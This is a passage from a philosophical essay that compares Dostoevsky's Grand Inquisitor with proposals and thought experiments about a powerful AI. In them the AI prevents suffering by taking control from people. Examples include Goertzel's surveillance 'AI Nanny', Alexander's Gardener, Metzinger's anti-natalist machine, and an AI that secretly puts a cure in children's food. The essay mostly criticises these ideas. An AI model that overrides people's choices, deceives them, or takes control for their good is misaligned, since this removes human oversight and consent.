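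The American Catholic novelist Flannery O'Connor went further. In 1961 she introduced a book by nuns in Atlanta about Mary Ann, a girl with a disfiguring cancer of the face, whom they had cared for from the age of three until she died at twelve. O'Connor complains that people now use the suffering of children to discredit God's goodness, citing Ivan as an example. Earlier ages, she says, felt less and saw more. Without the faith of those ages, she argues, people govern by a tenderness that is separated from the person of Christ and "wrapped in theory". Once tenderness has lost its source, "its logical outcome is terror", and she mentions forced-labour camps and the gas chamber.

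O'Connor does not spell out the logic, but her subject suggests what it might be. The nuns thought Mary Ann's life was worth having despite her tumour. A person who sees only suffering in such a life may start to think it would be kinder to end it. In 1939, for example, Hitler authorised doctors to give incurable patients a "mercy death", and under that authority they gassed some seventy thousand people in institutions. The organisers also wanted to save money and rid the nation of people they thought inferior, so mercy was at least partly a pretext, though one that many people found respectable.

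This danger is real for anyone who hates suffering more than he values the people who suffer. It does not apply to Ivan, who wants the girl alive and warm. O'Connor's sentence fails as a claim about logic if an unbeliever can have another reason to treat people as more than containers of pain, and she does not show that he cannot. Faith has not reliably protected against the danger either. The men who ran the historical Spanish Inquisition invoked Christ constantly, and many of them surely believed in him. O'Connor could say that they were cut off from Christ without knowing it, but if that is true of every cruel believer by definition, no evidence could count against her claim.

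O'Connor is more persuasive on how to love someone whose face repels you. She retells a story about the novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne, whose daughter founded the nuns' order. In a Liverpool workhouse, a sickly child attached itself to him and held up its arms. Hawthorne, who was fastidious and shy, picked it up. Ivan had said that the saint who warmed a beggar must have been forcing himself. Hawthorne probably was too, and O'Connor does not think less of him for it.

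### A revolt that stops somewhere

Camus thought rebels could avoid domination by remembering why they had rebelled. In the opening chapter of *The Rebel*, he imagines a slave who has taken orders all his life and suddenly refuses one. By refusing, the slave means that there is a line his master may not cross and that something in himself is worth defending. If he will risk death for it, he must think it matters more than his own life, and Camus infers that the slave believes it belongs to other people too. A rebel who goes on to enslave or slaughter others therefore attacks what he rose up to protect.

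If this is right, a consistent revolt leads away from domination. The weak point is the inference from what one slave deserves to what everyone deserves. A slave might think only that *he* deserves better, and some freed slaves kept slaves themselves. But the inference works well for Ivan, because he protests on behalf of children he has never met, and whatever makes it wrong to torture them does not depend on their relation to him.

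Camus does not tell rebels exactly where to stop, and a rebel can sincerely observe a limit that is in the wrong place. Camus admires Ivan Kaliayev, a Russian revolutionary who set out in 1905 to bomb Grand Duke Sergei's carriage but held back when he saw two children inside. Two days later, when the children were not there, he killed the Grand Duke and his coachman, and the authorities hanged him. Camus respects him for refusing an unlimited right to kill and for giving up his own life. But Kaliayev's death did nothing for the coachman, who had no more volunteered than the children had.

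Trade unions are a less bloody example. Camus credits them with taking workers from a sixteen-hour day to a forty-hour week within a century. He says they began from particular jobs and workplaces, while the revolutionaries began from a doctrine and forced reality to fit it. Reformers who set out to protect children have often worked in the same way as the unions. In Britain, an Act of 1889 made cruelty to children a specific crime and let the authorities remove a child from violent parents. Such a law would have given somebody the power to break into the privy in Ivan's story. It forbade a father to torment his daughter, but he could still think and say that he had been within his rights.

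Such reformers do sometimes go too far. From 1853, Parliament required parents in England to have their babies vaccinated against smallpox, and magistrates repeatedly fined those who refused. Parents campaigned against this for decades, and in 1898 Parliament exempted anyone with a conscientious objection. Whether or not the exemption was wise, the parents were able to make their benefactors change the law. The Inquisitor's subjects will not have that power, and will stop missing it after a generation or two.

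A defender of the link can reply that these reformers wanted only less cruelty, whereas Ivan demands an answer for all of it. Camus accepts the difference but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that a person should put right everything in creation that he can, and that afterwards "children will still die unjustly even in a perfect society". At best, human beings can reduce the sum of suffering, and he says that what remains will never stop being an outrage. On this view, one can think a child's death unforgivable without concluding, as the Inquisitor does, that somebody must get whatever power it would take to prevent every such death.

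Camus had already put a man like this into a novel. In *The Plague* (1947), bubonic plague strikes the Algerian city of Oran, and Father Paneloux tells the townspeople in his first sermon that they deserve it. Later he watches a small boy die slowly. Dr Rieux has given the boy a new serum, which fails to save him and may only have prolonged his suffering. Afterwards Rieux tells Paneloux that he will refuse until he dies to love a creation in which children are tortured. In Ward's account, Paneloux's second sermon offers no explanations. He will not promise that eternal joy could make up for the boy's suffering, but he says that Christians must still accept God's will.

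So both men grant Ivan's point about compensation. Paneloux consents to God's world and Rieux does not, yet they go on fighting the plague together. *Between Nihilism and Transcendence* (2015) presents the novel as Camus's attempt to bridge the divide between Ivan and Zosima, and Rieux seems to combine Ivan's refusal with something like Zosima's active love. Because Rieux is fictional, he can't show how often real people manage this. But his example shows that the combination is coherent, which it would not be if revolt against suffering logically led to domination.

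Rieux, the doctor in Camus's *The Plague*, restricts what people may do while the plague lasts but leaves them to judge for themselves whether he is right. He has patients taken from their families, by force if necessary, and refuses to give Rambert, a journalist stranded in the city, a certificate that might help him leave. But when Rambert says he means to escape and rejoin the woman he loves, Rieux neither tells him he is wrong nor reports him. Rambert eventually decides to stay.

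Ward doubts that Camus can justify the limits he sets on revolt. Camus wanted people to recover the ancient Greek idea that anyone who oversteps the bounds meets Nemesis, the goddess who punishes excess. Ward points out that this idea belonged to a religion, with its own rites and myths, that nobody practises now. Camus acknowledged this when he told an interviewer that he could not go to Delphi to be initiated. He also asked in his notebooks where human nature comes from, if there is such a thing, and never found an answer. Ward suspects that Christianity is the only Western tradition in which the Greek vision might survive, but Camus had rejected Christianity.

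This is a serious objection to Camus's hopes for a rebirth of European civilisation. It has less force against the claim that a revolt can keep within limits, because people can hold one another to a limit without agreeing on where it comes from. When the British Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills in 1833, some members were moved by the Gospel and others had different reasons. Mill owners had to let the inspectors in whether or not they shared any of those reasons.

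## Who argues that a powerful AI should prevent suffering at the cost of freedom?

Several writers have imagined an AI, or something as powerful, that ends suffering by taking decisions away from people, but most were not recommending it. To refute a moral theory, R. N. Smart invented a ruler who kills everyone painlessly. Thomas Metzinger's machine whose goal is for humanity to die out is a thought experiment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's aliens who cannot bear children's pain come from a science fiction story. Scott Alexander and Ben Goertzel did want a machine to take charge, but mainly to prevent catastrophes. None of the five argues that an AI should take away people's freedom of conscience to make them happy, as the Inquisitor does.

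Their schemes still share some of the premises that lead from Ivan's refusal to the Inquisitor's project: that no good justifies torturing innocents, that such suffering comes from freedom, that freedom is therefore not worth the suffering it causes, that no God will put this right, that most people cannot use freedom well, and that whoever can relieve them of this burden should do so.

*ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) defines a *superintelligence* as an AI that outperforms the best human minds in almost every field, including science, wisdom and social skill. This matters to the argument because the Inquisitor only claims to know better than his subjects, while a superintelligence might really know better.

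### The ruler with a painless weapon

*Negative utilitarianism* is the view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, or is all that matters. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a version that replaced the goal of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with the least avoidable suffering for all. He thought moral demands were clearer when stated negatively.

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering. Under the principle that we should minimise suffering, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart took it for granted that this would be wicked. An ordinary utilitarian can say it is wicked because it destroys the happiness in people's lives, but someone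 who counts only suffering cannot. Smart added that the same principle would allow the painless killing of unwanted children, perhaps under a system of state licences.

Knutsson lists philosophers who have endorsed the argument, among them J. J. C. Smart, Toby Ord and Torbjörn Tännsjö. It is strongest against people who give happiness no weight. Someone who gives happiness some weight, but suffering more, can spare humanity if he finds enough happiness to outweigh the suffering, though everyone's life then depends on that calculation. Ordinary utilitarians have a similar problem, because their theory would seem to imply that the ruler should replace human beings with happier creatures if he could.

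Smart admitted that his example of a ruler who blows up the world did not quite work against Popper, who also held two other principles, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", because such a ruler is presumably a tyrant. Smart replied that we object to tyranny, even the benevolent kind, because it leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer after the explosion.

This reply matters more for the Inquisitor than the weapon does. If freedom is valuable only because tyrants make people miserable, then a ruler who is sure he can end misery has no reason to respect it. Popper could have answered that a tyrant wrongs people even when he does not hurt them, but then he would have valued freedom for itself. Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* takes a similar position within negative utilitarianism, counting having one's autonomy "dwarfed" as a harm alongside suffering. When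 relieving some people would frustrate the needs of others, Häyry leaves the question to a fuller ethical analysis. A machine that followed his theory would have to count lost freedom as a harm.

Smart's ruler agrees with the Inquisitor that whoever can lift the burden should. Unlike the Inquisitor, he does not blame freedom for suffering or think people are too weak to be free. They lose their freedom only because he kills them. He shares Ivan's first premise, that no amount of happiness can justify a child's torture, but he would torture the child himself if that prevented enough suffering elsewhere, which Ivan would reject.

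### A machine that pities us

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that everyone recognises as superior to humans in both science and moral reasoning. It respects the values its makers gave it, wants to help, and has not gone wrong in any of the ways people usually fear.

The machine in Metzinger's scenario studies human beings and other animals and finds that they suffer far more often than they realise, because evolution has built self-deception into their nervous systems. It also notices that people think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier, and infers that, without knowing it, they care more about minimising suffering than about increasing joy. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best for all future conscious beings on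 earth if they never came into existence. In the scenario, people cannot see this because of their "existence bias", a drive to go on living almost no matter what it takes.

Anti-natalism is the view that it is bad to come into existence, so people should not have children. Metzinger says that its supporters generally want humanity to end peacefully, without killing anyone. He does not estimate how likely his scenario is. He wants to show that a machine could reach the anti-natalist conclusion out of compassion, without logical contradiction. He concedes that his premise about the amount of suffering may be false, or that people could make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain. The superintelligence might even make those changes for them.

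The concept of existence bias lets the machine dismiss the best evidence against it. If you tell the machine that you are glad to be alive, it will treat your gladness as a symptom of that bias. This is especially awkward for Metzinger, who does not believe there are moral facts for a machine to discover. His machine is only trying to make people's own moral intuitions consistent, and the wish to go on living is among their strongest wishes. If it conflicts with their wish to reduce suffering, somebody has to decide which one to give up, and data about the brain will not settle that. Metzinger might reply that people would give up the wish to live if they saw that it came from evolution, but their compassion came from evolution too.

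Metzinger describes the machine as explaining its findings kindly and trying to convince people, and Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, likewise describes an AI that people have built to help them think about ethics. An adviser that people can ignore doesn't take away their freedom. But Metzinger predicts that human beings would immediately declare war on the machine, and he does not say what it would do next. It has already concluded that they are "unable to act in their own enlightened, best interest", so it would have little reason to stop if they refused.

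The scenario therefore contains the Inquisitor's low opinion of human judgement and his sense of duty, but Metzinger ends it before anyone takes freedom away. He also blames suffering on evolution rather than freedom. Because he calls evolution blind to our interests, he has his own version of the premise that no God will put things right.

Uyar worries that a powerful AI might not need force. In one of his examples, a superintelligence has ended a third world war and prevented a dozen others, and nobody questions its ethics any more. It then announces that a hundred people must die tomorrow for the good of future generations. Uyar thinks some people would object, but others would accept the killings, much as believers accept that a disaster sent by God must serve a greater good. Similarly, the Inquisitor burned almost a hundred people before an approving crowd. Uyar warns against this kind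 of deference and does not argue for any of the Inquisitor's premises.

### The gardener and the nanny

The American blogger Scott Alexander argued for putting a machine in charge in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes at length. Belinsky had called Hegel's "Universal" a Moloch, and Alexander uses the name for competition that nobody controls. People who give up something good to gain an advantage tend to beat those who won't, so the others must give it up too or lose. A mill owner in 1830 who sent the smallest children home might lose business to one who kept them working. Both owners might have preferred a world without child labour, but neither could bring it about alone.

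Alexander's solution is to install "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He thinks superintelligence makes this achievable. He acknowledges that if someone coordinates everything from above, "you risk Stalin". He calls the choice between central control and deadly competition a really hard problem, but by the end of the essay he chooses the Gardener and calls it the only way. He also says he wants to kill God, meaning defeat the blind forces that now rule the universe and take their place.

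This is close to the Inquisitor's belief that freedom does too much harm, that no God will help and that somebody must therefore take over. But Alexander starts from a wish to save art, science, love and philosophy, not from the torture of innocents, and a Gardener who stopped people thinking for themselves would destroy part of what he was supposed to protect. Alexander also doesn't need to assume that most people are weak, because competition traps wise and kind people too.

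Alexander's claim that there is only one way out is too strong. Parliament freed mill owners from this trap in 1833 by barring children under nine from most textile mills, and the owners kept nearly all their other freedoms. Alexander could reply that Parliament already ruled the mill owners, while nobody rules over competing states or AIs. This is a good argument for agreements that rivals can enforce on the matters where they trap one another, but it does not show that they need a single ruler for everything.

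Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, made a more detailed proposal in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The paper describes a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. The system would keep dangerous technologies under control while people worked out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the time when machines become vastly more intelligent than their makers and change the world faster than anyone can predict.

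Goertzel gave five premises. First, nobody can realistically halt technological progress. Second, as technology advances, people need less money and intelligence to do enormous damage. Third, they also become less able to watch for it. Fourth, an AI Nanny would be easier to build than an AI that could safely launch a Singularity. Fifth, restricting new technology permanently would be undesirable. To show the danger, he asked readers to imagine what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do if they joined forces with terrorists.

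The Nanny would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing. Unlike the Inquisitor, who offers bread in exchange for freedom, Goertzel does not ask people to give up their freedom for these benefits. He wants the surveillance because of the terrorists, so someone could accept everything he says about disease and hunger and still see no need for a Nanny.

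Goertzel chose the name because a nanny leaves once the children grow up, whereas the Inquisitor's subjects never do. After two hundred years, however, his Nanny would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI, so humans would not simply get it back. The abstract of his later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever.

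Goertzel's Nanny would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The Inquisitor could not accept this rule, because his power depends on a secret that his subjects would hate. But the rule protects majorities, so it might not have stopped the burning of heretics in Seville, which most people there seem not to have objected to. Goertzel also thought it conceivable that some group would install the Nanny without asking anyone else's permission.

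He was not enthusiastic about being looked after, calling himself a rebel who hates bosses. He compared the Nanny to government, which he considered offensive but necessary. He shares the premises that people cannot safely use some of their freedom and that whoever can protect them should. He accepts a temporary and partial version of the conclusion. People under the Nanny could still think it was wrong and say so, and its goals require it to listen to thoughtful people who suggest it has misunderstood those goals.

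### Abolishing pain through biology

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering, which is more than the Inquisitor promises. *Wirehead Hedonism*, a statement of this abolitionist programme, proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to remove unpleasant experience from all living things. People's moods would still vary, but even their bad days would be pleasant. The last painful experience might be a minor pain in some obscure sea creature, and it might be possible to date it.

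In 2025 Pearce gave a talk, which he describes on HedWeb, about extending this reform to wild animals. He tentatively believes that life is rare in the universe. But if other planets have animals that suffer, he thinks AI from Earth will probably have to carry out "cosmic rescue-missions". He does not expect AIs with present designs ever to be conscious.

Pearce accepts something like the premise that whoever can relieve suffering should. But he thinks our genes cause suffering, so he does not need to take away anyone's freedom to judge good and evil. A person could feel no pain and still decide for herself what was right. His programme therefore answers only part of Ivan's complaint. If the girl in the privy had been unable to suffer, her parents would have hurt her less, but they would still have treated her vilely. Future biology also cannot undo what she did suffer.

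An adult who chooses such a change for himself gives up no freedom. No child can consent to her genes, whether or not they have been changed. The difficulty arises when parents, or whole peoples, want to keep the capacity for pain and pass it on. Somebody who could abolish it would have to either overrule them or leave their children to suffer.

### The aliens who could not bear it

Yudkowsky, an American writer known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, wrote a story about whether to prevent suffering at the cost of freedom. "Three Worlds Collide" (2009) is set in a future where, according to its opening instalment, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, "AI never worked", so its aliens represent AI only by analogy. They are much more powerful than humans and sincerely kind.

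The crew of a human spaceship first meets a different species, whom they call the Babyeaters. A Babyeater parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat about ninety-nine of them. The children can talk, and they protest and scream while being eaten. Long ago this prevented starvation. With advanced technology the Babyeaters could have stopped the extra births, but by then they considered the sacrifice the centre of morality, and their word for "good" means "to eat children". The humans are horrified. One asks whether the crew could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong, and an officer called the Confessor, who guards the crew's sanity, says he does not believe it works that way.

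The Super Happies, who arrive next, live almost without pain and feel about human childhood roughly as the humans feel about the Babyeaters. One reader, commenting on the fifth instalment, *Three Worlds Decide*, summed up their complaint: humans inflict pain on children who have never agreed that it is worth it. Ivan makes much the same complaint to God, while the Super Happies make it to human parents.

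In a passage that All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* quotes, the Super Happies propose to combine the values of the three species and compensate each for the changes it has to make. The Babyeaters would eat their children before the children became conscious. The children might still run away and scream by instinct, but they wouldn't feel anything. Humans would lose pain and embarrassment and acquire some of the Babyeaters' tastes. The Super Happies would take up art and humour. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Super Happies intend to change them anyway.

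The Super Happies treat people more fairly than the Inquisitor does in one respect, since they offer to change themselves too. But they would interfere more deeply, because they would alter what human beings want, while the Inquisitor tells people what is right and leaves their desires mostly unchanged. The altered people would presumably be glad of it, but their gladness could not show that they had been wrong to object beforehand. Ivan feared a similar change in himself when he said he must renounce the harmony while there was still time, before he joined everyone else in praising it.

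Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, as *Normal Ending* summarises it, humanity accepts the bargain. In the other, which he called the true one, the Confessor knocks out the ship's leader, Akon, who is sane but intends to keep his word to the aliens. The crew returns to Huygens, a colony of fifteen billion people, and blows up its sun to cut the aliens' route to Earth. The colony has three hours and forty-one minutes' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of its children. Its president demands nine hours, and her own Confessor knocks her out too. The ship's pilot shouts a last message to humanity, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

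This ending reverses Ivan's architect question, because the crew sacrifices innocents for human freedom instead of human happiness. They kill billions of people, including most of the colony's children, so that everyone else can remain capable of suffering. Ivan accuses God of the same thing, making children suffer for a purpose they never agreed to. The crew also behaves like the Inquisitor. A man who thinks he sees further than his lawful superior seizes power from him, and the pilot chooses his words so that the president will believe the aliens want to exterminate mankind.

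Many readers preferred the ending in which humanity gives in. All The Tropes has a good explanation, which is that people usually object to a life of unbroken pleasure because they imagine it as empty, like that of a rat pressing a pedal for stimulation until it dies. But the Super Happies have friends, make new things and explore space. Yudkowsky himself said they were as nice as aliens could possibly be while still opposing human values. The main remaining objection is that they do not give people a real choice.

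The reader who summed up the Super Happies' complaint also suggested switching pain off by default and letting people choose later to turn it back on. This would address the complaint about children and leave the decision to adults. Ivan might have accepted it, because he pleads only for children and thinks adults ate the apple knowingly. If the Super Happies refused, they would show that they cared more about ending pain than about consent.

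The Super Happies come closer than Metzinger's machine or Goertzel's Nanny to combining Ivan's horror at children's pain with the Inquisitor's willingness to take charge. They attribute the pain to human biology, not freedom, but blame human choices for letting it continue. They think they should end it because they can, and they will not accept a refusal. But Yudkowsky gave this reasoning to aliens, and he seems to have wanted readers to side with the humans who refuse.

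### Distrust and the wish for control

Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), connects Yudkowsky's outlook with Ivan's. He pairs Ivan's refusal of heaven with the Babyeaters, as protests that use the suffering of children against the idea of a benevolent creator. He is analyzing this outlook and does not propose that anyone take power. By "deep atheism" he means a distrust that extends beyond God to nature, tradition, institutions and even intelligence. A deep atheist does not expect any of these to look after human beings without evidence that they will.

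Carlsmith quotes what Yudkowsky wrote after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen. Yudkowsky said that if God existed, he would be angry enough to burn God down on his throne. Since he believes there is no God, his anger "burns to tear apart the way-things-are" and to remake the world. Ivan does not take this step. He can return his ticket to God, but someone equally angry who doesn't believe in God has no one to return it to, and may try to change the world instead. Carlsmith describes the result as a call for responsibility and vigilance.

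In his next essay, Carlsmith warns that people can easily slide from this distrust into wanting to master everything, and he gives Alexander's Gardener as an example. He shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook and his worry about AI, and he insists that someone who would accept power if it came legitimately is very different from someone trying to become a dictator. But he notices that people who fear an AI because it might seize control of the universe sometimes want that control themselves, for good purposes. They then have to say that the AI's pursuit of power is fine in itself and that only its values are wrong.

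Carlsmith says of Yudkowsky that one way to have no parents is to decide that everyone else is a child compared with you. This applies even better to the Inquisitor, who does not believe that a father in heaven is looking after mankind and who regards nearly all adults as children. Carlsmith points out that how much responsibility to take on depends on how likely a danger is, not merely on whether it is possible. It also depends on what would be lost by guarding against the danger, and on whether you would do better than the people you have stopped trusting.

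Deep atheism can also be an argument against the Gardener. If intelligence does not make a mind good, then a very intelligent ruler deserves no more trust than nature does until someone shows that its values are good. Yudkowsky accepts this, and it is the main reason he fears AI. The Inquisitor trusts neither God nor ordinary people, but he never asks why anyone should trust a hundred thousand rulers like him whom nobody can correct.

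The connection between distrust and control may be more psychological than logical. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) says that a personal tragedy or an encounter with nature's brutality can change a person's attitude to the universe, often through feeling and instinct rather than belief. He also explores a more hopeful attitude he calls "optimistic cosmism". Camus's Dr Rieux, who has watched a boy die of plague and expects no help from God, has good reason for deep atheism, but he continues to treat patients and shows no wish to govern Oran.

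## How far does the parallel between the Inquisitor and such an AI hold?

The parallel is close for an AI that pities people, decides they are unfit to choose for themselves and hides what it is doing to them. It fails for much of what people hope AI will do about suffering, such as curing diseases, because nobody has to give up freedom for that. It is hardest to judge when someone has to stop one person from hurting another. In such cases an AI can also go wrong in the opposite way, by respecting people's freedom so much that it knows a child is being tortured and does nothing.

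### Pity, contempt and secrecy

The Inquisitor gains almost nothing for himself by ruling, which makes him harder to stop than a greedy tyrant, because nobody can bribe him. A machine whose only goal was to reduce suffering would be like him in this respect, even if it felt no pity. It might also treat people's objections as another kind of distress to relieve.

Such an AI would have a better claim than the Inquisitor to know more than everyone else, but it would mostly know more about facts, such as which treatment works or what a new law will do. Whether to spend your last months having painful treatment or at home with your family depends on what you care about, and a doctor who knows far more than you still has no right to choose for you. Even if the AI predicted your choice perfectly and acted on it without asking, you would not have made the choice yourself. Most people would accept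 this in decisions about their pension but would hate it in decisions about their marriage.

The Inquisitor also has to lie, and a more powerful ruler might not need to. Deni Ellis Béchard's *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence* describes the thought experiment that became his novel. Everyone on Earth wakes up alone in a room. An AI tells them that it has separated them forever for their own protection, then creates a reality for each of them based on their desires. In such a world, the girl in the privy would be safe from her parents, but she would never meet another human being. The AI is open about the separation, but nobody agreed to it, and people can still think it was wrong. They keep their freedom of conscience but lose nearly everyone their choices could affect, whereas the Inquisitor lets his subjects live and sin together but makes their moral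 judgments for them.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) treats paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination as different ways help from an AI can go wrong. The Inquisitor is guilty of nearly all of them, which makes him easy to condemn. A real system might have only one of these faults, and its defenders could truthfully say that it was very different from him.

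People might also hand over their consciences without any ruler asking for them. The Inquisitor expects his subjects to bring him the most painful secrets of their conscience, and he promises that "we shall have an answer for all". People now ask chatbots whether to leave a husband or forgive a father. Sarah Elizabeth Hunt's *Inteligência artificial, Dostoiévski e o medo muito humano da liberdade* (2026) links AI and Dostoevsky through "the very human fear of freedom". A writer for the blog *the post calvin* wonders whether AI is a new Grand Inquisitor, "a benevolent pseudo-dictator of our own making".

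Asking an AI what to do is closer to what the Inquisitor wanted than surveillance or robots are, since he wanted people to be relieved that they no longer had to decide. But someone who asks for advice still has his own conscience, as Alyosha did when he went to Zosima. He can ignore the answer or ask a friend. The resemblance would become serious if nearly everyone consulted the same one or two systems and stopped checking what they were told, which could happen without anyone planning it.

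### Freedom and enough bread for everyone

The Inquisitor says that freedom and enough bread for everyone cannot exist together, because free people will never manage to share. Many people who work on AI expect it to produce so much that their failure to share would hardly matter. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope that such models could help "lift billions out of poverty". If machines can make plenty of everything, people may be able to have bread without giving up their freedom.

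Abundance weakens the Inquisitor's argument less than it seems to, because he predicted that people would fail to share food, not that they would fail to grow enough. He could cite present-day hunger as evidence, since the world already grows enough food for everybody, yet a United Nations report, *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World* (2025), estimated that about 673 million people went hungry in 2024.

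He would still be wrong to blame freedom. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy. A government that must answer to newspapers and voters has a strong reason to get food to hungry people in time, while a ruler nobody can remove may let them starve. Critics dispute some cases, such as Malawi in 2002, and democracies have been much less successful at preventing ordinary malnutrition than famine. But some of the worst famines of the twentieth century happened under governments that had taken away people's freedom and promised them bread.

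Abundance could even bring back the Inquisitor's bargain. If one company or government owned the machines that made nearly everything, and nobody else's work was worth paying for, everyone would depend on that owner for food. Even if the owner were generous for years and never asked for anything in return, people would still hesitate to oppose it. Whether abundance leaves people free depends on who controls it as well as on how much there is.

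The Inquisitor also believes that a man with plenty of bread and nothing to live for will destroy himself. The writer for the post calvin has a similar worry about a life in which AI provides everything, and asks, "What's left for us?" Yudkowsky tried to answer this in his Fun Theory essays, finished in 2009, which are about what would make life worth living once technology had removed the old hardships.

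In "High Challenge", Yudkowsky argues that we should not always make life easier, for the same reason that designers should not always make video games easier. Nobody would enjoy a game they won by pressing a button once. He wants technology to get rid of dull and degrading work so that people can take on better challenges. In "Amputation of Destiny", he complains about the science fiction of Iain M. Banks, in which kindly machine minds run a rich civilisation and the humans have become minor characters in their own story. In "Free to Optimize", Yudkowsky prefers that a powerful AI improve the world by giving it better rules, which people could understand and use to shape their own lives, rather than by stepping in like a god whenever somebody prays.

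The Inquisitor would reply that only a few strong people want challenges. But someone who has no wish to prove theorems may want a smaller challenge, such as growing prize leeks. The more serious problem is that somebody has to choose the rules. Even an AI that set them once and never interfered again would have decided more about how people live than any king has.

### Curing a childhood disease

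Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that wastes the muscles, mostly in boys. Many need a wheelchair by about age twelve and die as young men. Imagine an AI discovers a cure and publishes it, and doctors test it and offer it to families.

London and Heidari have a mathematical model of freedom, based on Sen's work, which helps to show why this is unlike the Inquisitor's project. What a person manages to do and be, *b*, depends on the resources he has, *x*, and the way he uses them, *f*. It also depends on his own characteristics, *c*, and the society he lives in, *s*:

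*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

His freedom, *Q*, is the set of all the results he could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them. One of their examples suits the disease well. A person with strong legs can live safely in a two-storey house, while someone whose legs are failing may not be able to live safely in the same house. The cure changes the boy's *c*, which makes his *Q* larger. His parents and neighbours have as much freedom as before, and all of them can still decide for themselves what is right.

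All of Ivan's examples are about cruelty, so they give a misleading picture of what preventing suffering involves. Saving the boy from the general would have required somebody to restrain the general. But much childhood suffering comes from disease, such as disorders caused by a faulty gene, and an AI could relieve it without restraining anyone or accepting any of the Inquisitor's views about freedom.

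But if the AI's owners gave the cure only to families who obeyed them, they would be using it as the Inquisitor uses bread, to secure obedience. The AI might also be tempted to hurry. Doctors need time to test a treatment and explain it to families, and boys will grow weaker while they wait. An AI that was sure of its cure could treat them sooner by secretly putting it in their food. Some boys would keep the ability to walk if the AI was right, but if it was wrong, it would have harmed children whose parents never had the chance to refuse.

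Some parents might refuse even a thoroughly tested cure. The boy is too young to decide, so a court may have to overrule them. This limits their freedom, but only in one matter, and after a public argument they can join and a decision they can appeal. A parliament can also repeal a bad law about who must have the treatment, even if doctors cannot take the new gene out of a boy's muscles.

### Watching every home

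An AI that stops child abuse is closer to Ivan's subject. Suppose a government puts cameras and microphones in every home, and an AI monitors them for violence against children and calls the police when it detects any. An officer would have reached the girl locked in the privy in Ivan's story within minutes, and it is hard to object to the cameras with her in mind.

The objection that such an AI would make mistakes is strong if the AI is poor, but much weaker if it is very accurate. Suppose there are ten million homes with children, and on a given night something terrible is happening in ten thousand of them. If the AI detects 99 per cent of these cases and raises a false alarm in only 1 per cent of the other homes, it will find 9,900 of the children, but it will also send the police to 99,900 innocent families. About ten out of every eleven alarms will be false. If the AI improves until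 it raises a false alarm in only one innocent home in ten thousand, it will send the police to 999 innocent families, and most of the alarms will be real.

Even an AI that never made a mistake would be watching millions of people who had never hurt a child. In London and Heidari's terms, it would expand the girl's freedom but reduce everyone else's, because nobody could spend an evening unobserved. They refuse to measure everything in a person's life on one scale, and think everyone has a claim to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life, so a government cannot simply add up the gains and losses. The girl was far below any such minimum, but a family that can never talk in private may have lost something basic too.

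Cameras do not directly take away freedom of conscience, since a father can think the law on beating children is wrong while an AI stops him from breaking it. The danger to conscience comes from deciding what counts as abuse. The jury in Ivan's story acquitted the father who flogged his daughter, and countries today differ on whether parents may smack their children. If the AI applies a definition that people have argued about and can change, it is enforcing their judgement, but if it works out its own definition and nobody can challenge it, it has started to decide right and wrong for them, as the Inquisitor does. A government that already had a microphone in every kitchen might also be tempted to listen for other things, and people who expect this will stop saying what they think.

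Less intrusive help is possible. A device could stay off until a child called to it for help, as the girl called to God. Parents could choose whether to have it, and the system could lapse unless parliament renewed it every few years. But cruel parents would not choose it, and a frightened child may never call. The easier this help is to refuse, the less it protects the children who most need it. Disease does not pose this problem, because the parents who decide whether to vaccinate a child are not the cause of the disease.

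An essayist in Comment writes that the "ominous shadow of AI" has made them long for another Alyosha. Neighbours who visited families as Alyosha visits Ilyusha's would notice a lot of cruelty without cameras. But the girl's parents were respectable, nobody knocked at their door that night, and there are too few people like Alyosha to visit every house.

Someone could use Ivan's principle against people who oppose the cameras. If no good can justify the torture of a child, their privacy cannot justify it either. The argument works only if the principle forbids *allowing* torture for the sake of a good as well as committing it. Ivan applies it that way to God. A government can answer that it does not know which children are in danger and could find out only by entering millions of homes where nothing is wrong. God did not have that excuse, and neither would an AI that was already listening.

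### The AI that stands aside

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined an AI of this kind in *Life 3.0* (2017). One of his scenarios for the distant future has a "protector god", an AI that knows almost everything and can do almost anything. It works to make people happy, but interferes only in ways that let them keep feeling in control of their lives. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

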